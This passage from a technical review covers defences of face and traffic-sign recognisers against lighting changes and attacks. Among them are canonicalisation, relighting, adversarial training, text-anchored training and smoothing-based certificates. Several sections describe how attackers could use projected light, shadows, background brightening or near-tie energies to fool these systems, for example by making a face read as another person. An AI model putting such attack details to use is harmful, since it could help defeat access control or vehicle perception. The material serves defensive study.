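This holds at any gain until a pixel clips. If the light doubles and the camera's maximum is 255, pixels of 100 and 200 become 200 and 255 instead of 200 and 400. Their mean is 227.5, so the canonical form is now 0.879 and 1.121. The brighter pixel is now only 1.28 times as bright as the other, instead of twice as bright. A better energy wouldn't help, because an object with pixels of 100 and 127.5 would also give 200 and 255 when the light doubled.

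An attacker can also change the canonical form without touching the object. If the picture includes a background pixel of 150, the mean is still 150, so the object's pixels still become 0.667 and 1.333. If the attacker brightens the background to 255, the mean rises to 185 and the object's pixels become 0.541 and 1.081. Their ratio is unchanged, so a recogniser that ignores overall brightness would be unaffected, but one that relies on standard brightness would receive an object 19% darker. Grey-world scaling has the same weakness in each colour channel. A tighter crop reduces the effect. If the background makes up a tenth of the picture instead of a third, the object's pixels move only to 0.623 and 1.246.

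### Which changes of light the method can undo

A T that is too large destroys the differences between objects, so a defender can't simply make it as large as possible. If T lets every pixel have its own gain, it can turn any picture without black pixels into any other. All such pictures then share one canonical form, and the recogniser can't tell the objects in them apart. A canonicaliser therefore has to assume a restricted family of lighting changes. Chen and colleagues proved the same limit for illumination invariants.

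Two objects can look identical with a lamp in one position and different when the lamp moves, so no function of the image alone can give the correct relit picture for both. The software has to guess the object's shape based on the examples it was trained on.

Even simple brightness changes fit the theory imperfectly. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) describes networks that have colour changes built into their structure, and extends this approach from hue to luminance by treating a brighter picture as a shift along a scale. But luminance has a minimum and a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising a value of 0.9 by 0.2 takes it only to 1, and lowering it by 0.2 then gives 0.8 instead of the original 0.9. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, found that treating luminance and saturation as unlimited shifts introduces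 appreciable artefacts. Their network places the values on a circle, so shifts never reach an end point. This fixes the arithmetic inside the network but can't restore detail that the camera clipped.

The condition that only one picture has the smallest energy can also fail. If two versions tie, Kaba and colleagues' method chooses between them arbitrarily. A near-tie is more useful to an attacker. Suppose a reddish version of a photograph has an energy of 0.050 and a bluish one 0.051. A faint light that raises the reddish version's energy by 0.002 switches the canonical form to the bluish one, so a tiny change in the photograph causes a large change in the recogniser's input. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out that Kaba and colleagues' method does not guarantee the continuity that would rule out such jumps.

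### Training a network to choose the transformation

Kaba and colleagues propose two ways to find h(x). One searches for the transformation that gives the lowest energy E, which can be computed by a trained network. The other avoids the search by using a network that outputs the transformation directly. This network must be equivariant, which means its output has to follow changes in its input exactly. If the image becomes twice as bright, for example, the estimated gain must double. The mean has this property automatically, but a general-purpose network doesn't.

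*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes a way to use an ordinary network when T is a short list. The system applies every transformation on the list to the image, runs each result through the network, and picks the transformation whose output best matches a fixed reference. For light, the list could be a grid of colour corrections, and the network would have to run once for each.

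A canonical form can be consistent but still unsuitable for the recogniser. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) show this with rotated pictures in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*. If the canonicaliser turns every picture upside down, the recogniser gives the same answer for all rotations of an image, but that answer may well be wrong. They therefore add a training term that penalises the canonicaliser for rotating the training pictures, which they assume are already upright.

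They tested the remedy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with a ResNet-50 classifier. Without a canonicaliser, the classifier was right on 85.8% of the original pictures and 44.9% on average across eight rotations. With a canonicaliser trained only on the classification task, the figures were 78.5% and 77.5%. Adding the penalty raised them to 83.4% and 82.1%, so accuracy on the original pictures was still 2.4 points lower than without a canonicaliser.

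A small canonicaliser can reduce accuracy much more than a larger one. In a test on outlining objects with Mask R-CNN, a canonicaliser with 0.2 million parameters lowered the score on upright pictures from 45.6 to 35.8, while one with 1.9 million lowered it only to 44.5. Each canonicaliser kept its score the same across all four rotations tested, so checking for consistency alone would not have revealed the difference.

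The image tests covered only rotations. For lighting, the penalty would train the canonicaliser to leave the lighting in the training photographs unchanged, so those photographs would define the standard lighting. This could be a problem if the enrolment pictures were taken in a well-lit office but visitors arrive at night.

### Searching with foundation models

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents FoCAL, a method that avoids training a canonicaliser. It relies instead on foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks trained on vast datasets. FoCAL produces many versions of a photograph, ranks them by how typical they look, and passes the most typical one to the recogniser.

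The ranking can combine two energies. The first uses CLIP's scores for all the possible labels:

E_CLIP = α × (mean score) − β × (highest score)

The first energy is low when one label stands out from the rest. The second energy comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise. The system adds noise to the picture, has the generator predict that noise, and uses the average squared error of the prediction as the energy. This error tends to be lower for pictures that resemble the generator's training data.

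Trying every combination of colour corrections would take too long, so FoCAL uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a smooth statistical model to the energies measured so far, then tests a version that looks promising or whose energy is still uncertain. Singhal and colleagues say this typically finds a good solution in 50 to 100 evaluations. Their main lighting tests used fewer, with 35 for colour and 12 for contrast. These tests used only the CLIP energy, with α = 1 and β = 0.5.

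The team applied random colour and contrast shifts to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images and used CLIP to recognise them. FoCAL raised average accuracy over plain CLIP by 9.9% for colour shifts and 4.1% for contrast shifts (apparently percentage points). For the largest shifts, the gains were nearly 15% and 12%.

These tests suit the method unusually well. The colour shift multiplies each channel by one number across the whole picture, and the contrast shift raises every pixel to the same power. FoCAL searches the same two families of changes, so a nearly perfect correction was always available. The simulated light never causes clipping, because the channel multipliers are always below 1. The tests contain no shadows, side lamps or projected patterns, and the team drew the shifts at random instead of choosing them to cause errors. The gains are therefore good evidence about colour casts and poor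 contrast, but very little evidence about lighting attacks.

FoCAL corrects colour less accurately than supervised methods, which learn from photographs whose true light colour is known. On a colour-correction benchmark, the median angle between the estimated and true light colours was 6.4° for FoCAL, 1.3° for a supervised method from 2017 and 9.97° for grey-world scaling. Singhal and colleagues explain that FoCAL looks for typical light rather than neutral light. For example, a candlelit dinner typically looks orange in a picture. The supervised method is the better choice when the colour of the light is the only problem, and it is also likely to be much faster. FoCAL's colour search took 5.2 seconds per picture on an older graphics card, in code the team had not optimised for speed. That is too slow for use in a car and a long wait for someone at a door.

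The CLIP energy can also be used to distinguish day from night. Singhal and colleagues used a relighting model to render 2,000 street scenes both by day and by night, and selecting by CLIP energy picked the day version 91% of the time. But this test only required a choice between two finished images. With a real night photograph, a relighting model would first have to produce the day version and invent whatever the darkness hid.

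Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only invertible transformations, and that many real changes aren't invertible. For non-invertible changes, they claim only approximate invariance, and only in some easier cases. They also acknowledge that an invariant output can be wrong, because the recogniser may still handle the lowest-energy version badly.

### The cost to pictures that were already fine

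A search can also make a good photograph worse. Singhal and colleagues' rotation tests on ImageNet show the size of this loss. The last column gives the share of pictures that would have to be randomly rotated for FoCAL's gains on them to equal its losses on upright ones.

| Classifier | Upright, % correct: alone / with FoCAL | Randomly rotated, % correct: alone / with FoCAL | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
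| ResNet-50 | 73.3 / 64.4 | 49.0 / 62.4 | 40% |
| ViT | 79.4 / 72.7 | 58.8 / 71.2 | 35% |
| CLIP | 77.1 / 75.2 | 67.0 / 73.9 | 22% |

If the losses for lighting were similar, FoCAL would make a camera worse overall unless bad lighting was common. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues therefore add two gates in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026). Their energy is a score S of how much an image differs from the training pictures. The system searches only if S(x) is above a threshold τ, and it keeps the result only if S has fallen. They report that this preserves most of the accuracy on ordinary pictures.

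The choice of energy also affects the results. On a benchmark of rotated objects, a ResNet-50 scored 48.0% without canonicalisation, 48.3% with an energy based on the classifier's own label scores, and 60.7% with one based on distance to similar training pictures. FoCAL's lighting tests also used label scores, though from CLIP. A distance-based energy might therefore be worth trying there, although Lindner and colleagues tested geometric changes rather than lighting.

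An attacker can try to avoid triggering the gate by looking for a light that causes an error while keeping S just below τ, so the system skips the correction. The attacker can also use light that pushes S above τ, which sends the picture through the search, and try to exploit any weaknesses the search may have.

### Separating a face from its lighting

A system can estimate a face's albedo and shape, then render the face under a standard lamp. Riklin-Raviv and Shashua (1999) did this in *The Quotient Image* with as few as two example faces photographed under different lamps.

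The method assumes that all faces have the same shape and differ only in albedo. Dividing a photograph of one person by a photograph of a reference face under the same lamp then cancels the shading:

Q = ρ_new / ρ_reference

The quotient image Q doesn't depend on the lighting. Multiplying it by a picture of the reference face under any other lighting gives a picture of the new person under that lighting.

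For example, Anna's face has three patches with albedos of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and the reference face has an albedo of 0.5 everywhere. The system photographs her with a lamp 37° to the right.

| | Left cheek | Forehead | Right cheek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, lamp to the right | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Reference face, same lamp | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Quotient image | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Reference face, front lamp | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
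| Anna converted to the front lamp | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last row is exactly Anna's enrolled image. The conversion raises her similarity score from 0.93 to 1.00.

In practice the system doesn't know where the lamp was. Without shadows, a weighted sum of three photographs under different lamps can reproduce a matte face under any distant lamp, so the system only has to find three weights, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃). It does this by minimising

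½ Σ |A_i x − α_i y|²

over the weights and the scale factors α_i. Here y is the new photograph, and A_i x is example face i under the candidate lamp. The sum runs over all the example faces, so the search looks for one lamp under which they all resemble the new photograph, apart from their brightness. In their version of *The Quotient Image*, Shashua and Riklin-Raviv prove that this finds the true lamp if, for some choice of the α_i,

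(ρ₁² + … + ρ_N²) / ρ_new = α₁ρ₁ + … + α_Nρ_N

at every pixel, where ρ₁ to ρ_N are the albedos of the N example faces. Real faces meet this condition only approximately. They also differ in shape, but the researchers report that the method tolerates this well once the faces' centres and sizes line up.

Shadows are harder to handle. With the lamp 53° to the right, Anna's left cheek and the reference face's left cheek both have a brightness of 0, so their quotient is 0/0 and can't be used to find her albedo. A wrong estimate of the lamp's direction leaves the original shading in the result. If the system assumes a front lamp when the lamp was 37° to the right, the quotient becomes 0.35, 0.96 and 1.25, as if Anna had one dark cheek and one pale one.

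Projected light can make the method produce a clean picture of someone else. For the projector that turned Anna's image into 0.40, 2.00 and 2.80, the method computes a quotient of 1, 4 and 7 when it assumes a front lamp. Those values are five times Beth's own quotient of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, so the system would convert Anna's photograph into a bright, well-lit picture of Beth.

Recent relighting models replace the shared shape with one that a network estimates for each face. Huang, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *FusionRelight*, split a portrait into albedo and surface normals. The normals determine how much light each point would receive from a chosen environment, and another network combines the results and adds small corrections. The training includes a consistency term:

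| A(R(I, E₁)) − A(R(I, E₂)) |

R relights the portrait I for environment E₁ or E₂, and A estimates the albedo of the result. The term is small when both relit portraits appear to have the same albedo. The final model is fast enough for live video, taking 11.9 milliseconds per picture on an NVIDIA RTX 2060, a modest graphics card.

A relighting model can only learn about the lighting in its training pictures. *Light Up Your Face* (2026) lists the usual sources of these pictures: laboratory rigs that photograph people under controlled lamps, ordinary face photographs, and pairs of pictures relit by computer. One large set of relit pairs describes its lighting with spherical harmonics, the coarse patterns underlying the nine basic images. This lighting has no sharp projected shapes, so a model trained on it would probably treat a projected pattern as part of the skin.

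### Attacking the canonicaliser itself

An adaptive attacker has to fool both the canonicaliser and the recogniser, which is sometimes easier than fooling the recogniser alone. FoCAL's CLIP energy favours pictures with one very high label score, whichever label it is. As an example with invented scores, suppose the attacker shines a faint pattern on a stop sign and the system compares two versions of the photograph.

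| Version | Stop sign | Parking meter | Umbrella | Energy (mean − half the highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As photographed | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Bluer | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The recogniser would correctly label the image "stop sign" without a canonicaliser, but with one, the system picks the bluer version because it has lower energy and labels it "parking meter". The attacker needs only one version in the search to give a wrong label a high enough score, and a wider search gives the attacker more versions to try.

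The search does little to stop a white-box attacker. Choosing the lowest energy is an abrupt step with no useful gradient, so Kaba and colleagues train through it with a substitute gradient, a standard method called the straight-through estimator. An attacker can use the same method to optimise a light pattern against the whole system. He could also use a black-box search, although FoCAL would slow him down because it needs seconds for each picture.

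A defender can compute the energy from the object alone, which prevents the attacker from using the background, and limit the search to corrections that the site's lamps and daylight could require, which leaves fewer versions to exploit. The system can also run the recogniser on both the original and the canonical picture and reject the image if the results differ. This would catch the attack in the stop-sign example, because the recogniser still classifies the original photograph correctly. It would not help against light that makes the recogniser misclassify both pictures. None of these measures has a published test against an adaptive lighting attack, so the defender needs to test them on the complete system.

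### Whether relighting changes the person's identity

If the camera recorded nothing from a dark cheek, a relighting model fills it in from what it learned about other faces. The result may look natural but lack a scar or have a slightly different eye. Huang and colleagues warn that models that build a picture in repeated random steps, such as diffusion models, can alter facial details. Such a model can also return different faces for the same photograph, so an impostor gets a new chance with each run unless the operator uses the same random numbers every time.

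Relighting research usually doesn't measure how well a method preserves identity, which face recognition depends on. Huang and colleagues tested FusionRelight on 32 people who were not in its training data, and it had the lowest pixel error of the methods they compared. They also examined example pictures, speed and the contribution of each component. But pixel error is a poor guide to identity. An eye measuring 40 by 20 pixels fills about 0.3% of a 512 by 512 picture, so a large error there barely changes the average but could noticeably change a face embedding. *Pixel Cube* (2026), a diffusion method that can brighten under-exposed faces, states that professional-style relighting preserves identity, based on visual inspection of example results.

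A defender can measure how relighting affects recognition by comparing a face recogniser's similarity scores before and after relighting, using many pairs of photographs of the same person and many pairs of different people. Relighting should raise the scores for same-person pairs whose original lighting differed. The scores for different people deserve more attention, because a model that fills dark areas with average-looking skin could make everyone look more alike. If these scores rise, the old threshold lets in more impostors, so the operator has to set a new one and measure again how many rightful users the system rejects. FusionRelight's training includes a term for preserving identity. If a relighting model's identity term used a particular face network, the test should use a different network, because the model may have learned to keep the first network's score high without preserving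 the face.

Enrolled photographs should go through the same conversion as new ones, so that any systematic change affects both. A liveness check, however, needs the unconverted photograph, because a relighting model may give a flat print the shading of a real face.

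## Training for hostile lighting and certifying the result

Normalisation and canonicalisation change the picture. A defender can also change the recogniser by training it on pictures that show the kinds of lighting it must withstand. This adds no computation at recognition time and no extra component in front of the network for an attacker to exploit. How much it helps depends mostly on which lighting the training pictures contain.

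### Random changes of brightness and colour

Augmentation is the method that takes the least computation. Each time the training program shows the network a picture, it first alters the picture at random and keeps the label. For lighting, it might add a constant to every pixel (brightness), multiply every pixel by a constant (contrast), shift the hue or change the gamma. A network trained on stop signs in thousands of tints is less likely to rely on one shade of red to recognize them.

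Networks without this training can be very fragile. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) tested an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 74.4%. An attack that tried random brightness changes of up to 40% cut this to 19.6%. A version trained with augmentation and a term that rewards consistent answers was still 70.4% accurate under the attack. Training doesn't account for all of this improvement, because this version also takes a vote over randomly altered copies of each picture. The formula for the brightness changes doesn't clip pixel values, so the attack may have used values that no camera could record, which would exaggerate the fragility.

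A smaller experiment on German traffic signs found a more modest benefit. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019), Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues measured lightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and searched for the smallest change that fooled a small network. This change averaged 0.365 after ordinary training and 0.398 after training that included pictures with altered lightness.

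Augmentation of this kind applies the same change to every pixel. If Anna's two cheeks are equally bright in the original picture, they stay equally bright under any setting of brightness, contrast, hue or gamma. A side lamp makes one cheek brighter than the other, so the training data includes this effect only if the original photographs do.

### Relighting the training pictures

Adding side light and shadows to training images requires knowing the shape of what is being lit. One option is to render virtual scenes, where the shape is known exactly. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues, 2026) used a virtual camera that took 102,197 steps through a simulated environment. At each step, the software rendered the view under a default light and nine other skies, tracing light rays to make shadows and reflections realistic.

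The team conclude that simple brightness and colour changes are a poor substitute for ray-traced light. Their network reached 21.7% on ImageNet after training with ray-traced light and 18.4% after training on the same scenes with simple changes. But the 18.4% comes from a reduced version of the test, which trains the final classifier on only 50 pictures per category, so the two figures aren't comparable and don't establish the conclusion, though it is plausible.

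The other option is to relight real photographs. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, describe a way to do this for faces that needs no estimate of the albedo. They write a photograph as

I = R · f(N, L)

where R is the albedo, N the surface normals, L the nine numbers that describe distant light on a matte, convex object, and f the resulting shading. Under a new light L′, the picture becomes

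I′ = I · f(N, L′) / f(N, L)

Because the albedo cancels, the program only has to estimate the normals and the original light, then multiply each pixel by the ratio of new shading to old. If the shading at a point falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a brightness of 0.30 becomes 0.15.

The formula divides by the estimated shading, so small errors in the estimate matter most in dark areas. If the true shading at a point is 0.05 and the program estimates 0.04, relighting the point to a shading of 0.4 makes it ten times brighter instead of eight. The formula also leaves out cast shadows and assumes that lamps are distant. It can therefore prepare a network for a lamp at the side of a porch, but not for a projector.

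### Searching for the worst lighting

Random relighting wastes most of its effort on light that the network already handles. Adversarial training replaces the random choice with an attack. Written as a formula, the aim is to find network weights θ (theta) that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed L′ of loss(θ, I′, label) ]

Training alternates between an inner search, which finds the lighting that most increases the current network's error, and an outer search, which adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The inner search has to be repeated because the worst lighting changes as the network improves.

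Zhang and colleagues' attack on faces could serve as the inner search. It looks for the L′ that minimises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the relit and original photographs, while keeping each of the nine numbers within ε of its original value. At each of ten steps, it calculates which direction lowers the similarity for each number and moves that number by ε/10 that way.

To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues took 16 pictures of each person, relit eight and compared them with the other eight. They report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a random pair of pictures of the same person scores higher than a random pair of pictures of different people. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The attack chose its lights using only FaceNet, so the last two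 columns show how well those lights work against other networks.

| Relit pictures | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Random light, ε = 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.942 |
| Light found by the attack, ε = 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.849 |
| Random light, ε = 0.8 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.884 |
| Light found by the attack, ε = 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

At ε = 0.4, random light barely affected FaceNet, while the attack raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 0.4% to about 10%. That share is one minus the AUC, which covers every threshold, so it doesn't give the rate at which a door system set to one threshold would turn people away. The pictures also became less natural as ε grew, according to two automatic measures of image quality. With larger lighting changes, light from below did the most damage, so a tester with a single lamp might well start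 there.

The physical evidence is thin. The team photographed one volunteer, computed a harmful light, and had a robotic arm move a bulb until the lighting on the volunteer's face resembled it. FaceNet's similarity score fell from 0.71 to 0.59, compared with 0.31 for the computed picture, so the real lamp achieved only about 30% of the predicted fall. A single bulb can't reproduce every combination of the nine numbers, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

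Zhang and colleagues did not retrain any of the networks, so their experiments don't show whether training on such pictures would help. It might, because the search covers only nine numbers and the harmful lights carried over between networks, which suggests that the weakness is shared rather than specific to FaceNet. But a network might learn to recognise the relighting program's errors instead of learning to cope with real lamps. It might also learn to ignore so much shading that different people begin to look alike, which would increase false matches even as the success rate of dodging attacks fell.

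Computation is another obstacle. Ten search steps for each training picture multiply the computation needed for training by roughly eleven. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network to propose a harmful light in a single step, which would avoid most of the extra computation. Its lights lowered FaceNet's AUC on CelebA only to 0.963, so training against them would use weaker lights than the full search can find. A defender who tries either method should test the recogniser on photographs taken under real lamps and measure both false matches and false non-matches.

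### Lighting as a training signal

The methods described so far train the network to ignore lighting. Zhu and colleagues also train it to keep track of the lighting, on the theory that human vision estimates a scene's lighting and then compensates for it.

They build on contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the training rewards it for giving similar lists to pictures that belong together and different lists to the rest. For a picture with list q, a partner with list k₊ and a pool of other pictures, the loss is

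−log [ exp(sim(q, k₊)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, k)/τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the pool, and τ (tau) is a constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. In the usual version, the partners show nearly the same view. Zhu and colleagues reserve an eighth of the list for a second loss of the same form, in which the partners are pictures under the same sky, whatever they show. The network minimises the sum of the two losses.

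They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output. Averaged over three runs, ImageNet accuracy was 21.7% with the lighting loss and 20.2% without it. Both are low because the network had learned only from the simulated scenes. A classifier given only the seven eighths of the output devoted to content scored 20.6%, so much of the gain came from also using the lighting numbers. Giving half the output to lighting lowered accuracy to 19.4%. On a set of photographs taken in poor light, object recognition hardly changed (28.7% to 28.9%), though the network became better at identifying the type of lighting.

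When the team replaced ray-traced light with simple brightness and colour changes, the benefit was no larger than the variation between runs. In ordinary training with labels, the benefit was 1.2 points. These gains are small and were measured on unmanipulated pictures, and the study included no attacks. A classifier that uses the lighting numbers might give an attacker something extra to manipulate, since those numbers are meant to change when a lamp changes the light.

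### Anchoring traffic signs to their descriptions

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of defences against shadows and natural light. Its method, LAMDA, trains the network to match pictures of signs to sentences such as "white sign, red border, number 50", without showing it any altered lighting. These descriptions hold true in sun and shade, so a network that ties its pictures to them may depend less on the lighting.

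Before training, a vision-language model describes the training pictures of each type of sign in a sentence. A frozen text encoder from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and averages them to give one reference list per type. It does the same for the signs' short names. During training, a small add-on network, the adapter, converts the recogniser's internal features into a list of the same kind. The recogniser then minimises

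L = L_label + λ L_description + μ L_name

L_label is the usual penalty for choosing the wrong label. L_description penalises the network if the adapter's output is closer to another sign's description than to the right one. L_name gives partial credit to labels whose names are similar to the correct one. Each label's target is sigmoid(s/c), where s is the similarity between its name and the correct name, c is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5 and the similarities are 1 for the correct name "speed limit 50", 0.8 for "speed limit 60" and 0.2 for "no entry", the targets are 0.88, 0.83 and 0.60. The similarity of two names doesn't indicate how dangerous it is to confuse the signs.

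After training, the team discard the adapter and the text, leaving an ordinary recogniser that runs at its usual speed. They trained four networks on two sets of traffic signs, GTSRB (43 German types) and LISA (16 American types), with λ and μ both set to 1. The table gives the accuracy after standard training and the change in percentage points with LAMDA.

| Signs and network | Unaltered pictures | Shadow attack | Natural-light attack | Printed patch |
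|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 96.0 (+4.0) | 61.4 (+12.5) | 75.8 (+3.6) | 50.4 (+4.4) |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 96.1 (+3.9) | 56.7 (+9.3) | 73.8 (+2.3) | 55.3 (+5.1) |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 99.5 (+0.5) | 71.1 (+3.3) | 75.6 (+1.0) | 66.9 (+2.2) |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 99.0 (+1.0) | 68.1 (+8.2) | 71.1 (+4.3) | 58.9 (+1.9) |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 99.3 (−0.2) | 61.6 (+4.7) | 48.4 (+2.4) | 51.5 (+3.6) |
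| LISA, ResNet-34 | 98.6 (+0.9) | 58.4 (+6.5) | 42.3 (+13.2) | 56.8 (+7.9) |
| LISA, Swin-T | 98.7 (+0.9) | 60.5 (+4.5) | 40.8 (+11.3) | 53.0 (+2.1) |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 98.9 (+1.0) | 60.2 (+10.2) | 43.3 (+1.5) | 43.6 (+2.8) |

LAMDA improved accuracy under every attack, for every network and on both datasets, but the improved networks were still far from safe. ResNet-18 on GTSRB had the largest gain under shadows and still misread about 26% of the shadowed signs.

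The two extra losses worked much better together than separately. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB, the description loss alone raised accuracy under shadows by 3.0 points and the name loss alone by 4.9, while using both raised it by 12.5. Doubling the weights of both losses made the network perform worse than one with standard training on unaltered pictures and under natural light. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced the text with irrelevant content, accuracy under shadows fell 6.4 points below standard training, which suggests that the content of the descriptions matters.

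They compared LAMDA with nine other defences, choosing the best settings for each:

- Three change the training: label smoothing, which makes the network less confident, augmentation with blur and noise, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.
- Five alter the picture before recognition: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels per colour, a median filter, histogram equalisation, and random resizing with padding.
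- Randomised smoothing combines the answers for many noisy copies of the picture.

Each of the nine defences lowered accuracy in at least one test, often badly. Label smoothing lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 37.8 points under shadows on LISA, and random resizing lowered both ResNets' accuracy by about 22 points on unaltered GTSRB pictures. LAMDA had the largest gain in 14 of the 16 combinations of network, sign set and light attack. Both exceptions were for ViT-B/16 under natural light. On GTSRB, histogram equalisation gained 5.2 points against LAMDA's 4.3. On LISA, LAMDA gained 1.5 points, less than two defences that would be easy to try, reducing the brightness levels (3.7) and JPEG compression (1.7).

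Histogram equalisation changed most of the other GTSRB results very little, in many cases by exactly 0.001 points. That would be one picture in 100,000, and GTSRB contains fewer pictures than that, so these entries presumably mean no change. But equalisation alters nearly every picture, so one would expect at least a few answers to change.

Other figures also call for caution. Adding LAMDA's gains to the standard accuracies gives 99.99% on unaltered GTSRB pictures for all four networks, which is unusually high and uniform for such different networks. The two ResNets started from about 96%, whereas Ditzel and colleagues' plain network had reached 98.6% on the same 43 sign types, so part of LAMDA's gain may come from making up for weak standard training. Randomised smoothing cut ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered LISA pictures by 71.8 points but ResNet-34's by only 0.02, which looks more like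 a fault in one set-up than a property of the method. The code is public, and a defender should reproduce the results before relying on them.

The attacks were weak because none was adaptive. MohajerAnsari and colleagues generated all the attacked pictures against two other, fixed networks and showed the same pictures to every recogniser. They leave testing against attackers with direct access to the recogniser for future work. Such attackers could use existing techniques, because a network trained with LAMDA is an ordinary network once training ends. The comparison also left out adversarial training, which the team describe as the most widely adopted defence, because they allowed only methods that train on unaltered pictures.

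The physical trial used printed bars rather than manipulated light. The team stuck two of them on a real 35 mph speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances, between 76 centimetres and 4.6 metres. Four networks with standard training read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the LAMDA versions in 12 of 16. That is encouraging for printed patches, but the evidence about shadows and natural light still comes only from digital tests.

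### A proof for changes of brightness

An untested attack might succeed no matter how many others a defender has tried. Even for brightness alone, testing increases of 10% and 11% doesn't rule out a failure at 10.5%. A robustness certificate covers untested changes within a defined range. It is a proof that no input change in that range can alter the model's output, or that the output changes only with a stated small probability.

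TSS obtains certificates from randomised smoothing, but it varies the brightness of the whole picture instead of adding separate noise to each pixel. The system draws a random brightness change from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, adds it to every pixel, and classifies the result with the network. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label.

Suppose pixels range from 0 to 1, the random brightness shift has a standard deviation σ of 0.2, and the network gives the correct label with probability at least 0.9 and any other label with probability at most 0.1. If an attacker adds a constant b to every pixel, the network receives the original picture with its brightness shifted by b plus the random amount. The attack therefore only moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to b.

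In the worst case for the defender, the network is right for all brightness changes up to some cut-off and wrong beyond it. For 90% of the curve to lie on the right side, the cut-off has to be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is 0.256. Moving the curve by 0.256 puts half of it on the wrong side and ties the vote. With any smaller move, the correct label still wins. The general condition is

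|b| < (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the two probabilities, and Φ⁻¹ (the inverse of phi) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Here it gives 0.1 × (1.2816 + 1.2816), or about 0.256, which is 65 grey levels on the usual scale of 255. At b = 0.2, the correct label is certain to keep at least 61% of the vote. At b = 0.3, the system may still be right, but the proof no longer applies.

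A larger σ doesn't automatically certify a larger change, because it also makes the network's task harder. If doubling σ to 0.4 lowered the probability of the correct label to 0.75 and raised the other to 0.25, the limit would be 0.270, only slightly higher than before.

The system can only estimate the probabilities. Li and colleagues used 100,000 random changes per picture and a cautious lower limit on p_A, which leaves a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. If the network needs a millisecond for each changed version, certifying one picture takes 100 seconds. The proof covers only the voting system, so an operator who saves time by running the plain network once per picture has no guarantee.

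### Adding contrast

For brightness and contrast together, TSS replaces each pixel x with

eᵏ (x + b)

where k is zero for unchanged contrast. The certificate is harder to derive because a contrast change also stretches the random brightness. In the example, if σ is 0.2 for both random quantities and the attacker raises the contrast by 10%, the limit on b falls from 0.256 to about 0.206.

The contrast term matters to a defender because it models changes in the strength of the light. A stronger lamp multiplies the light from every point, and after the camera's gamma curve the pixel values are still multiplied by a constant. A contrast range of ±40% therefore covers light from about a third to about twice its original strength, as long as no pixels clip and the camera doesn't adjust its settings. Adding b to every pixel is more like adding haze from stray light in the lens.

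TSS correctly classified 70.0% of 500 ImageNet pictures with a certificate against any brightness change of up to 40%, and 61.4% when the contrast could also change by up to 40%. Under Li and colleagues' adaptive attacks, 70.4% remained correct when only brightness changed and 68.4% when both did. The proof for brightness is therefore nearly as strong as it could be, while the proof for both changes together may be somewhat pessimistic.

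Later methods have improved these numbers only slightly and mostly cover more kinds of change. *GSmooth* (2022) certified 82.5% of pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against brightness and contrast changes of up to 0.4, where TSS had certified 82.4%. *General Lipschitz* (2023) added the gamma curve. It certified 66% of pictures for any gamma between 1 and 2, compared with 54% for an earlier method. Combined changes remain difficult to certify. When contrast and brightness could change by up to 20% and the picture could also shift by up to 15 pixels each way, 6% of pictures were certified.

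### Clipping and uneven light

The proof in TSS depends on the attacker's brightness and the random brightness adding together, which does not hold when pixel values are clipped. If an attacker raises patches of 0.85 and 0.95 by 0.2, the camera records both as 1, but the formula gives them different values, 1.05 and 1.15. A certificate of 0.256 therefore doesn't cover a picture in which the extra light saturates an important part of the sign.

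Mohapatra and colleagues' method, Semantify-NN, does include clipping. It puts an extra layer in front of the network that computes

min(max((1 + c) x + b, 0), 1)

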